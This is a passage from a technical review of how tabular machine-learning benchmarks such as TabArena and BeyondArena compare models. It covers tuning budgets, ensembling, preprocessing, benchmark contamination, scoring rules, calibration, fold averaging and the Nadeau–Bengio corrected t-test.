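According to *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), researchers have not agreed on a solution to overtuning. Repeated cross-validation has the best support. Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling the validation split for every trial slightly raised the odds of overtuning overall, but cut them by about a quarter for holdout validation with AUC. Earlier work found that keeping a separate set of rows for the final choice made results worse, because the search had less data. BeyondArena uses five rounds of five-fold inner cross-validation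 on tables with fewer than 500 training rows. In a test reported in *Beyond IID*, this always beat ordinary eight-fold cross-validation and left the ranking almost unchanged (Kendall's tau of 0.93).

### Default, tuned and ensembled

A search over 201 configurations produces 201 sets of validation predictions, and post-hoc ensembling uses all of them. The usual method starts with the configuration with the best validation score and then repeatedly adds whichever configuration most improves the averaged predictions, allowing repeats. A configuration picked 3 times in 20 rounds gets a weight of 15%. The method needs no further training.

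The table shows how much each step adds in TabArena. The scores are Elo ratings, which are fitted to pairwise wins so that a 400-point lead predicts a win about 91% of the time. An untuned random forest has a rating of 1,000. The uncertainty is roughly 25 to 30 points either way.

| Algorithm | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 |
| TabM | 1,348 | 1,455 | 1,552 |
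| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
| CatBoost | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 |
| XGBoost | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 |
| Linear model | 856 | 882 | 919 |

CatBoost leads with tuning alone but falls to fourth with ensembling. Its lead over TabM and LightGBM in the middle column is within the uncertainty, but its lead over RealMLP isn't. The ratings predict that CatBoost beats RealMLP on 67% of datasets with tuning alone, and that RealMLP beats CatBoost on 61% with ensembling.

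Erickson and colleagues argue that a benchmark without ensembling misrepresents what the models can do. That is right for someone who wants the best possible predictions, but ensembling makes prediction slower. An ensembled RealMLP takes about 10 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, compared with half a second for a single tuned one and a tenth of a second for tuned CatBoost. The middle column is therefore more relevant to someone who needs fast predictions. The first column is more relevant to someone with no time to tune, and there CatBoost is well ahead of the other models in the table.

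Ensembling helps only if the configurations make different errors. Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, compared models on tables they generated from 316 physics equations and found that ensembling measurably improved only RealMLP. They suggest that on clean data from an exact formula, different configurations of an algorithm converge on the same function and so make the same errors.

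The way a suite validates configurations also affects how models rank. Nine of the 13 earlier benchmarks that Erickson and colleagues reviewed used a single validation holdout for every dataset. When they simulated this in TabArena, every model scored much worse than with eight-fold cross-validation, and the ranking shifted in favour of models that already use ensembling. This is probably because eight-fold cross-validation produces eight predictors to average, while a holdout produces one. A model that averages many predictors internally, as TabM does, loses less from a holdout than a single network does, so holdout benchmarks partly measure whether a model has built-in ensembling.

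### What counts as an equal budget

Suites can equalise the number of trials, the time, the hardware or the quality of the set-up. No rule is neutral.

| Rule | Tends to favour | Evidence from TabArena |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of trials | Neural networks, which take longer per trial | Per 1,000 rows, the full search takes about 6,600 seconds for RealMLP and 420 for LightGBM |
| Same time | Fast boosted trees, and foundation models that skip tuning | In RealMLP's time, LightGBM could try about 3,000 configurations |
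| Same hardware | Trees if everyone uses ordinary processors (CPUs), neural networks and foundation models if everyone uses graphics processors (GPUs) | On CPUs, about 16% of the runs of TabM and another network hit the one-hour limit, compared with under 0.1% on GPUs |
| Best known practice | Models whose developers help with the set-up | The search spaces for RealMLP and TabM came from their authors, and those for the boosted trees from earlier studies and the benchmark team |

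TabArena combines the first and last rules, with the time limit as a safeguard. It ran TabM and the foundation models on GPUs and most other models on CPUs. This setup seems best for measuring how accurate each model can be. It is less useful to a company with a fixed monthly computing budget, which should also look at training times.

BeyondArena gives each tuned model only 25 random configurations, because more would have taken too much compute on 142 datasets. A random search of 25 trials has a 22% chance of trying at least one configuration from the best 1% of a search space, while 200 trials have an 87% chance. Small budgets thus favor algorithms with good defaults, such as CatBoost, and foundation models, which BeyondArena does not tune. RealMLP still came first overall, so a larger budget would probably widen its lead over the foundation models. Results also depend on which configurations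 are drawn. TabArena tries one fixed set of 200 random configurations per algorithm, so it can't measure this variation.

BeyondArena also set unequal time limits. Tuned models got four hours for each cross-validation and an extra hour for predicting. The foundation models TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2 got 12 hours, because five were too few on the larger tables and, unlike the other models, they cannot stop early with a usable result. The longer limit helped them, but the curators had to turn off TabICLv2's internal averaging on the five largest datasets to make it finish, which probably hurt its results.

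A suite can also compare models with a reference pipeline, a complete system that a practitioner could run without special knowledge. The suite exempts this pipeline from the rules for individual models. TabArena uses AutoGluon, an automatic tool that trains and combines several kinds of model, and gives it four hours per training set. If a carefully tuned new model can't beat it, practitioners have little reason to switch. TabPFNv2, after tuning and ensembling, beat AutoGluon on the tables small enough for it to handle. On the full suite, a simulated ensemble of all the models in TabArena beat AutoGluon and every individual model, and both trees and neural networks contributed to it. Erickson and colleagues conclude that new models that improve such an ensemble are more valuable than models that only beat boosted trees.

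### Preprocessing as a hidden advantage

BeyondArena converts a table's dates, text and identifiers into numbers in the same way for every model, then applies steps specific to each model. It converts each date into ten numerical columns and each text into 32 numbers computed by a pretrained language model.

Grouped data have a column that names the group, such as a hospital code. If each row has its own label and the test hospitals are new, BeyondArena deletes this column, since a model could otherwise learn facts about hospitals that don't appear in the test data. If the whole group shares one label, BeyondArena replaces the column with 50 columns that summarise the group.

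*Beyond IID* tested these choices by removing them. On data with a label for each row, keeping the group column gave a ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.43 against the original, which means that about 28% of model pairs changed order, ignoring ties. On data with one label per group, leaving out the summary columns gave a tau of 0.81, or about one pair in ten. Most models did better with BeyondArena's preprocessing, but TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially without it, and *Beyond IID* concludes that the suite understates that model on grouped data. This weakens the earlier finding that foundation models struggle with unseen groups, at least for TabPFN-2.6. The suite has only 18 grouped datasets, so removing one step from a few of them can change a ranking substantially.

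The choice of text encoding mattered less. On short texts, the language-model encoding was usually better than a classical method based on word counts, but the ranking did not change. On long texts, the classical method was nearly always better, and the tau between the rankings was 0.89.

*Beyond IID* recommends adding preprocessing for grouped data and text to the search space, so that tuning can select what suits each algorithm. That would remove the hidden advantage, though a larger search space also increases the risk of overtuning. Preprocessing can't be equalised completely, because some models, such as TabPFN, transform the columns internally before making predictions. Tenachi and colleagues left such steps on and recorded which were active in each run, which seems the most a suite can do without impairing a model.

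### What pretrained models get for free

A foundation model with fixed settings needs no validation rows, so it can use all the training rows as context. In the nested example above, it sees 1,000 rows, while each of the eight fold models trains on 875. The tuned models' disadvantage is small in this case because the average of the eight still draws on every row. It is larger when tuned models set aside a single holdout. Tenachi and colleagues held out 20% of the rows, so with 50 rows available, the tuned models trained on 40. They reported this gap but did not correct for it. Hiding rows from the foundation models would have tested them in a way nobody uses them, and giving the tuned models extra validation rows would have given them more data in total.

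Pretraining takes a lot of computing, and comparisons usually leave this out, as they do for image models pretrained on large photo collections. This is reasonable for someone who downloads a finished model, because the developer has already done that computing, but it means that "no tuning" is true only for the user. Most foundation models also have at least one setting that works like tuning, the number of times they repeat a prediction with the input shuffled. Tenachi and colleagues tested theirs with one and with eight repeats.

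### Benchmark tables in the pretraining data

If a model was pretrained on a benchmark table and its labels, nested cross-validation can't remove the leak, because it happened before the benchmark began. The risk depends on the pretraining data. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 were pretrained only on synthetic tables, so they can't have memorised a real one. Other models were pretrained on real tables, and language models on much of the public web.

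Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, examined Tabula-8B, a language model that reads table rows as text. Its developers trained it further on about four million tables from the web and GitHub. They acknowledged that up to a third of their benchmark tables might occur in that collection, but expected this to have little effect. Gorla and Puduppully searched the collection for the contents of the ten datasets, out of 165, on which the model was most accurate. Eight were contaminated in some way.

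The simplest case was a dataset about women in the US labour force, on which Tabula-8B was 99.6% accurate. The training collection contained all 753 of its rows, labels included, though some columns had slightly different names. Five other datasets were tables of share or Bitcoin prices, and the closing price that the model had to predict appeared in its training tables. In the least obvious case, the model had to give the weekday of an exercise session from its date. The collection did not contain this dataset, but 844 unrelated records had one of its dates next to the correct weekday, an overlap that the usual precaution of removing duplicate rows would not have caught.

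Gorla and Puduppully also trained a control from the same base model, using general instructions and examples of the answer format but no other tables. This format divides a column's values into four groups of about equal size, from lowest to highest, and the model has to say which group a number belongs to. On 12 financial datasets, Tabula-8B scored 66.1 points above a baseline that always guesses the most common class, and the control scored 48.2 above it. On 14 other datasets, the two were level, at 6.5 and 6.7 points above the baseline. This fits the idea that Tabula-8B's advantage came from memorised prices but doesn't prove it, since practice with tables could simply help most on financial ones. The search covered only the model's best datasets, so it doesn't show how common contamination was among the other 155.

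Foundation models pretrained on real tables are a less clear case. TabDPT's published list of 122 pretraining datasets shares at least eight with TabArena, including heloc, wine_quality, APSFailure and the Amazon access requests, though the versions may differ. Tenachi and colleagues tested whether models do better on datasets from their pretraining. They compared TabDPT's rank on 28 regression datasets from its pretraining with its rank on 37 similar datasets it had not seen, and the gap was no larger than for models without that exposure. Their similar test of Real-TabPFN-2.5 had only one dataset on each side, so it is weak evidence.

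They estimate that the test would have missed any effect smaller than about one rank. Leading models often differ by less than that, so the test can't show whether contamination determines which model ranks first. The result does suggest that any overall effect is small, because an advantage of one rank on eight of TabArena's 51 datasets would improve a model's mean rank by only about 0.16.

Newly generated tables avoid the problem. Tenachi and colleagues drew fresh data from every physics equation, and TabPFN-3 still led the tuned and ensembled models in nearly every comparison, so memorised rows can't explain its lead there. But tables from exact equations are unlike the customer and patient records in the main suites. For real tables, Gorla and Puduppully recommend treating Kaggle datasets and share prices as contaminated unless someone shows otherwise, and generally leaving them out.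 BeyondArena would then lose part of its collection. The precaution makes sense when a suite ranks language models but is unnecessary for models trained only on artificial tables.

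## The score used within each dataset

After the models predict the test rows, a suite has to turn each set of predictions into one number. Suppose two of four transactions are fraudulent, and three models each estimate the probability of fraud for every transaction.

| Model | Fraud 1 | Fraud 2 | Honest 1 | Honest 2 | Accuracy | AUC | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
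| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 75% | 0.50 | 1.73 | 0.25 |

Accuracy is the share of rows that a model classifies correctly. Turning a probability into a class requires a threshold, usually 0.5. At that threshold, model B misses the second fraud and looks worse than model A. At 0.3, B gets everything right and A calls all four transactions fraudulent, so the order reverses. The best threshold depends on costs. If a check costs €5 and a missed fraud costs €100, it pays to check every transaction with a fraud probability above 5%.

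Accuracy is also not very informative when one class is rare. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a model that never predicts fraud is 99% accurate. Researchers have still relied on accuracy heavily. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) cites a survey in which about 97% of published classifier results were error rates, which are one minus accuracy.

In this example, AUC (short for ROC AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment ranks above a randomly chosen honest one. It needs no threshold because it depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving all of B's probabilities would leave B's AUC at 1.00. *Beyond IID* gives the lack of a threshold as the reason BeyondArena uses AUC on two-class tasks. The TALENT suite uses accuracy on these tasks.

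Log-loss and the Brier score use the probabilities themselves, and lower is better for both. For two classes, with $y_i$ equal to 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ the predicted probability of fraud,

$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big], \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Log-loss and the Brier score differ most on confident mistakes. Model C gave a legitimate payment a 99.9% probability of fraud. That row adds 6.9 to the log-loss sum, but no row can add more than 1 to the Brier sum. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, the same as C's, but its log-loss of 0.69 is far better than C's 1.73.

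For regression, most suites use the root mean squared error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i - y_i)^2}$$

Squaring gives large errors most of the weight, and the best single prediction under RMSE is the mean. Under the mean absolute error (MAE), it is the median. If three similar houses sold for €100,000, €110,000 and €300,000, the best prediction is €170,000 under RMSE and €110,000 under MAE, so a model built for one score can look poor on the other. (RMSE is in the units of the target, so a suite has to rescale it before combining datasets.)

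### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability can't improve the expected score by reporting something else. It is strictly proper if any other report makes the expected score worse. In symbols, if $q$ is the true distribution, $p$ is the reported one and lower scores are better, a proper rule $S$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[S(q, y)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[S(p, y)\big] \quad \text{for every } p$$

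*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that much of the theory of proper scoring rules comes from weather forecasting and prediction markets, where the aim is to get forecasters to report their true beliefs.

Take an event with a true probability of 30%. The expected Brier score for reporting $p$ is

$$0.3\,(1-p)^2 + 0.7\,p^2 = (p - 0.3)^2 + 0.21$$

which is lowest at exactly $p = 0.3$. With the absolute difference between $p$ and the outcome instead of its square, the expected score is $0.3 + 0.4p$, and the best report is a false 0%. Accuracy doesn't reward lying in this way, but it can't separate an honest 30% from a careless 1%, because both lead to the same predicted class. AUC can't detect probabilities that are all too high. Log-loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

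### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, for example, the events to which it gives a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. A model that always predicts the overall fraud rate is calibrated but useless, because it doesn't separate fraudulent cases from legitimate ones. Log-loss and the Brier score reward both calibration and the ability to separate cases.

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to each of a large group of predictions, but only 70% of them come true. Its expected log-loss on them is 0.76. Replacing each 90% with 70% lowers it to 0.61. Post-hoc calibration learns such a correction from predictions on rows the model did not train on. For two classes, a correction that keeps the predictions in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged, so calibration matters mainly in suites that score with log-loss.

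BeyondArena scores tasks with three or more classes by log-loss, because it is a proper scoring rule, and does not calibrate predictions by default. *Beyond IID* tested the decision not to calibrate by applying structured matrix scaling, a calibration method, to the saved predictions of all 11 models after tuning and ensembling. The uncalibrated default did better in only 18% of cases, which fits two models out of 11. Calibration made only TabPFN-2.6 and RealMLP worse, and it helped tree-based models most. Kendall's tau between the rankings with and without calibration was 0.85, which corresponds to about four of the 55 pairs of models changing places.

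BeyondArena's multiclass results therefore somewhat understate how well a user could do with tree models by adding calibration, which takes little compute. *Beyond IID* recommends calibrating by default from now on, except for the two models that calibration hurt. But that exception rests on test results from the same suite, so it would be cleaner to treat calibration as another setting to tune on validation data.

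### A lead in AUC that does not carry over

Two strong models can nearly tie on one score and differ clearly on another. *TabICLv2* (2026), a report by that model's developers, compares it with RealTabPFN-2.5 on TALENT's two-class datasets. On accuracy, TabICLv2 has a mean rank of 4.98 and RealTabPFN-2.5 has 4.82, where lower is better. TabICLv2 ranks clearly better on AUC (3.31 against 4.62) and log-loss (2.83 against 3.78). The report concludes that TabICLv2 gives better probabilities, a difference that accuracy largely hides.

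The choice of score can also reorder whole families. De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *High Performance, Low Reliability*, tested 11 models on 112 of TALENT's classification datasets, all with at most 10,000 rows. They measured reliability with conformal prediction, which turns probabilities into lists of plausible classes:

1. Train the model on 80% of the training data and predict the other 20%.
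2. For each of those rows, compute one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
3. Find the cutoff that about 90% of these values stay below.
4. For a new row, list every class for which one minus its probability is below the cutoff.

These lists contain the right class about 90% of the time, regardless of the model's quality. That average can hide problems. For example, lists with one class might be right 60% of the time while lists with five classes are always right. De Melo Costa and colleagues therefore computed this coverage for each list length and reported the lowest value.

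| Models | AUC | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Four foundation models | 0.874 to 0.890 | 0.494 to 0.517 |
| Three boosted-tree models | 0.862 to 0.864 | 0.532 to 0.544 |
| Logistic regression | 0.823 | 0.578 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.637 |

Foundation models have the highest AUC, but boosted trees have better coverage. The coverage gap is small on these datasets but large on 20 artificial datasets with a lot of noise and poorly separated classes, where foundation models reached a coverage of 0.614 and boosted trees 0.840.

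De Melo Costa and colleagues conclude that boosted trees offer more trustworthy uncertainty estimates. Their artificial data support this better than their real data. Nearest neighbours, the least accurate method, comes first on the coverage measure, so a high value does not show that a model is good. Because the measure takes the lowest value among several groups, a few rows can determine the result. The measure may also penalise accuracy directly. In a two-class task, a model that is right more than 90% of the time has to leave some of its lists of candidate classes empty to bring its coverage down to 90%. Empty lists never contain the right class, and the published formula does not exclude them.

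Calling foundation models badly calibrated as a family seems too strong, partly because in BeyondArena's calibration test the trees had the most to gain from calibration and TabPFN-2.6 had nothing to gain. The safer conclusion is that the model with the best AUC is not necessarily the best calibrated, particularly on noisy data.

### Proper scores that disagree

Many foundation models predict a whole distribution for a numerical target, not only one value. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, argue that suites waste this information when they score only the mean, as TabArena does with RMSE. Their alternative is a family of scores called energy scores, with a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 2:

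$$S_\beta = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y|^\beta - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|^\beta$$

Here $y$ is the true value, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the predicted distribution. Every $\beta$ below 2 gives a strictly proper score. At $\beta = 1$ it is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a common score for distributional forecasts. At $\beta = 2$ it is the squared error of the mean, which is not strictly proper because it depends only on the mean of the predicted distribution.

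If a model predicts a single value, the second term is zero and the score is the error raised to the power $\beta$. Landsgesell and colleagues used this case to show how the ranking depends on $\beta$. Five invented models predict the curve $\sin x$ for $x$ between −3 and 3:

| Model | Rank at β = 0.2 | Rank at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 too high | 2 | 1 |
| Exact, except 2 too high on a short stretch | 1 | 4 |
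| Curve shrunk by 20% | 4 | 3 |
| Curve shifted sideways by 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Always predicts 0 | 5 | 5 |

The score is the average of the absolute error raised to the power $\beta$, so lower is better. If one model is off by 0.1 everywhere, and a second is off by 2 on one fifteenth of the range and exact elsewhere, their ranking depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 2$, the first model scores $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the second scores $2^2/15 = 0.27$. At $\beta = 0.2$, the first scores 0.63 and the second scores 0.08. Neither ranking is wrong. Setting $\beta = 2$ suits someone who can tolerate a constant small error but not an occasional huge one.

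The same researchers then built *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a suite of 101 regression datasets that reports dozens of scores. They found that rankings of real models also shift with the score, mostly among models that perform similarly, and that some models that do well on point predictions rank lower on predicted distributions. By CRPS, EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 lead the 51 entries with mean ranks of 8.72 and 8.73, but their differences from the next few entries are negligible. Foundation models rank far ahead of the other families on this score. TabICLv2 has a mean rank of 14.1, while the best tuned RealMLP has 25.7 and CatBoost 36.6. Models in the suite train on at most 2,400 rows, which favours foundation models, as Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge.

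Training a model on the score used for evaluation doesn't guarantee the best result on that score. When Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned a TabPFN model with different energy scores, the version trained with $\beta = 0.5$ was among the best at every $\beta$ they tested.

Evidence from classification is mixed on whether different scores rank models similarly. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which rankings by Brier score and log-loss had a Spearman correlation of 0.15. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.88 between the same two scores across several model sizes. The two studies compared different sets of models. Scores probably agree least when the models perform about equally well or when one of them makes a few very confident mistakes.

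### Averaging over folds

Cross-validation gives one set of test predictions per fold. Accuracy, log-loss and the Brier score are averages over rows, so with folds of equal size, averaging the fold scores gives the same result as scoring all the rows together. For other scores, such as RMSE, the two results can differ. If two folds of equal size have RMSEs of 1 and 7, the average is 4, but the RMSE of the pooled rows is $\sqrt{(1 + 49)/2} = 5$.

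The F1 score shows the problem most clearly. It is popular for rare classes and combines precision, the share of predicted positives that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the true positives, false positives and false negatives.

| | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
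|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold one | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Fold two | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Pooled | 9 | 2 | 11 | 0.58 |

For the same predictions, the average of the two fold scores is 0.49 and the pooled value is 0.58. Some software instead averages precision and recall over the folds first. Here those averages are 0.90 and 0.45, which give an F1 of 0.60.

Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found all three methods in published work, usually with no statement of which one had been used. On a real text-classification task with 1% positives, they got an F1 of 58% by pooling, 69% by averaging F1 and 73% by averaging precision and recall. They then simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times for a classifier with a known F1 of 80%. Only pooling was almost unbiased. Averaging F1 gave results that were too low, because a fold scores zero if the classifier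 predicts no positives in it. Leaving those folds out gave results that were too high.

This bias can change which algorithm ranks first. An algorithm that predicts few positives will sometimes predict none in a fold. It then scores zero on that fold and drops in the ranking, so fold-averaged F1 favours algorithms that produce more false positives. The bias is worst when positives are rare and the folds are small.

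Forman and Scholz recommend pooling the counts for F1 but averaging the folds for AUC. Suppose the model from fold one gives frauds 0.9 and honest payments 0.6, while the model from fold two gives them 0.5 and 0.2. Each model ranks its own fold perfectly, but pooling the predictions puts fold two's frauds below fold one's honest payments and lowers the AUC to 0.75. Pooling penalises the models for using different scales, even though AUC isn't meant to measure calibration. On a task with 38 positives, Forman and Scholz found fold AUCs between 87% and 96%, with an average of 92%, but a pooled AUC of 80%. Widely used software was not a reliable guide at the time, because two parts of the WEKA toolkit followed different conventions.

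### Choosing a score

The score should match the decision that the predictions will support. A bank that can investigate only the 200 most suspicious transactions a day needs a good ranking, so AUC is a reasonable choice, although a score for the top 200 alone would fit better. An insurer that sets prices from predicted probabilities needs log-loss or the Brier score. *Beyond IID* defends RMSE by arguing that point predictions better matched the purpose of almost all the regression datasets its curators examined. This is a fair argument for a general suite, but not for a warehouse that has to keep enough stock for a week of high demand. For the warehouse, Landsgesell and colleagues would use a version of CRPS that gives more weight to the costly end of the distribution.

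Announcing the score before anyone trains a model also helps, because developers can then design their models for it and nobody can later pick the score that favours a preferred model.

A second score is most useful if it measures something different from the first. On 48 two-class biomedical datasets, *TabBioMed* compared the ranking by AUC with the ranking by PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. The median Spearman correlation was 0.926, so PR-AUC adds little to AUC. Log-loss adds more, since its correlation with AUC was lower and fell from 0.705 to 0.489 as the classes became more unequal. The Brier score's correlation with AUC fell from 0.774 to 0.498. AUC and log-loss therefore make a good pair for classification, as RMSE and CRPS do for regression when the models predict distributions. If the two scores rank different families first, a suite should publish both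 rankings, because users who need probabilities should choose a different model from users who need only an ordering.

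## Testing a difference on one dataset from cross-validated scores

Each algorithm has one score per outer split. Suppose a neural network and a boosted-tree model run on the same ten random splits of one table, each with 80% of the rows for training and 20% for testing. The network's AUC is higher by 0.012 on average, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.015. The network may have the higher expected AUC on data of this kind, or the difference may be due to chance in which rows ended up in this table.

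Researchers often settle this with a paired t-test, which divides the mean difference $\bar d$ by an estimate of its standard error. With $K$ splits and a standard deviation $s$,

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{K}} = \frac{0.012}{0.015/\sqrt{10}} = 2.53$$

If the two algorithms were equally good and the ten differences were independent draws from a normal distribution, $t$ would fall outside ±2.26 only 5% of the time. The researcher would therefore report a significant difference. With 100 splits and the same mean and standard deviation, $t$ would be 8.0, which looks like overwhelming evidence even though the researcher has no more data than before.

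### Why the scores move together

The calculation fails because the differences are not independent. Two random 80/20 splits of a table share, on average, 20% of their test rows and 80% of their training rows, so unusual rows shift many scores in the same direction. In ten-fold cross-validation the test sets do not overlap, but any two training sets still share eight of their nine folds, and each row used to test one predictor is also used to train the other nine.

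The standard deviation $s$ can't reveal this. It measures how much the splits differ from one another, so anything that raises all the differences together leaves it unchanged. Let $v$ be the variance of the difference on a single split and $\rho$ the correlation between two splits. Then

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = v\,(1-\rho)$$

The t-test uses $s^2/K$ as the variance of $\bar d$. On average that equals $v(1-\rho)/K$, which leaves out the term $v\rho$. This term does not shrink as $K$ grows, so adding splits makes the test worse.

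Nadeau and Bengio (1999) show in *Inference for the Generalization Error* that, for a given dataset, random splits are independent draws from the set of all possible splits, so the t-test is valid for the average difference over that set. Two different algorithms almost never tie exactly on that average, so with enough splits the result is nearly always significant, even if the algorithms would be equally good on new data.

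Dietterich simulated pairs of equally good algorithms to measure how often each of five tests gave a false positive (its Type I error rate). The paired t-test on random splits gave so many false positives that he advised against ever using it. The t-test on ten-fold cross-validation had a somewhat elevated false positive rate but was the best at detecting real differences.

Nadeau and Bengio ran a similar experiment on a letter-recognition dataset with 20,000 rows. They drew 500 samples of 300 rows and compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose distance measure they had distorted until the classifier was no better than the tree. They set the tests to allow 10% false positives, but the uncorrected t-test on random splits produced far more.

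The same problem affects papers that report a score as "0.85 ± 0.015", where 0.015 is the standard deviation over the folds. Baygin and colleagues point out that this standard deviation describes how much the scores differ between folds and is not an uncertainty interval.

### Why the data can't supply the missing term

It would be convenient to estimate $\rho$ from the scores themselves. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that for K-fold cross-validation no estimator of the variance is unbiased under every distribution of the data. Nadeau and Bengio had already proved a similar result for random splits, and their argument shows what is missing. It uses three quantities:

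- $a$, the variance of the loss difference on one test row
- $b$, the covariance between two rows in the same test set
- $c$, the covariance between test rows from two different splits

With $m$ test rows per split,

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = c + \frac{b-c}{K} + \frac{a-b}{Km}$$

The spread of losses within a test set gives an estimate of $a-b$, and the spread between splits then gives one of $b-c$, but nothing in the table gives an estimate of $c$ alone. If an unusual sample of rows shifts every loss difference by 0.01, both spreads stay the same, and the result looks exactly like a typical sample from a population where the true difference is 0.01 larger. Telling the two cases apart would require a second sample.

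The theorem still allows estimators that are slightly biased, rely on an assumption about the algorithms, or use extra training runs. It doesn't justify the naive estimate, though. In the earlier conference version of their paper, Bengio and Grandvalet confirmed in numerical experiments that naive estimators can grossly understate the variance.

### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

Nadeau and Bengio replace the unknown correlation with a guess. Dividing the two formulas for $\text{Var}(\bar d)$ and $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ gives

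$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\mathbb{E}[s^2]$$

Now suppose the loss on a row depends only on the row, whatever training set the predictor came from. Two splits are then correlated only because they share test rows. If one row's loss difference has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over a test set has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{test}}$, and the covariance between two random test sets works out at $\sigma^2/(n_{\text{train}}+n_{\text{test}})$. The correlation is therefore the share of rows in the test set:

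$$\rho = \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}+n_{\text{test}}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}$$

The corrected statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{K} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}$$

With 80/20 splits, the added term is 0.25. In the example, $t$ is then $0.012/(0.015\sqrt{0.35}) = 1.35$ with ten splits and 1.57 with 100. As $K$ grows, $t$ rises toward a limit of $0.012/(0.015\sqrt{0.25}) = 1.6$. Significance requires about 1.96 even with unlimited splits, so with this mean and standard deviation, adding splits cannot make the result significant.

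The table shows how large the mean difference would have to be, if the standard deviation stays at 0.015.

| Splits | Needed for significance, naive test | Needed for significance, corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.015 |

These thresholds are also the half-widths of 95% confidence intervals. After 100 splits, the corrected interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.027 and the naive one from 0.009 to 0.015. The corrected threshold falls quickly at first, because a standard deviation estimated from five numbers is unreliable, and then levels off. This fits Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, in which using more than 15 splits hardly improved the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference.

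Smaller test sets don't raise the limit. With 90/10 splits the added term falls to 0.11, but each test set is half as large, so $s$ rises. If all the variation comes from the test rows, $s$ becomes 0.0225 and the limit stays at 1.6. More rows do help. With 100 splits, the same difference of 0.012 would be significant on a table with about 60% more rows.

Few splits can also hide a clear difference. Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019), in *Validating the Validation*, reanalysed a large comparison of models that predict whether a chemical compound is active in a laboratory test. They showed the three-fold results of a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM, a classifier that separates the classes with as wide a margin as possible) on two of these tests. From their AUCs, one can work out both versions of the t-test, using an added term of 0.5 because a third of the data is held out:

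| | SVM's lead, fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Mean | Naive t | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test A | −0.060 | 0.350 | 0.040 | 0.110 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Laboratory test B | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 6.2 | 3.9 |

With three folds, $t$ has to exceed 4.30 to be significant. The larger lead on A is plainly noise, since its test folds have 30 to 35 compounds and one fold contains a single inactive compound. On B, the SVM won every fold by several times the uncertainty of each AUC, yet the corrected result falls just short of significance. Most people would rightly trust the SVM's lead on B. Three numbers are too few for a t-test, and a test on the individual compounds would use much more data.

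### How good the guess is

Nadeau and Bengio call their approximation "gross" but defend it as better than setting $\rho$ to zero. It should suit models that change little from one training set to the next, such as a linear model with few columns and many rows. They expect it to be poorer for decision trees and nearest neighbours, whose predictions can change a lot when a few rows differ. The test is too cautious if the true correlation is below the guess, and still gives too many false positives if it is above.

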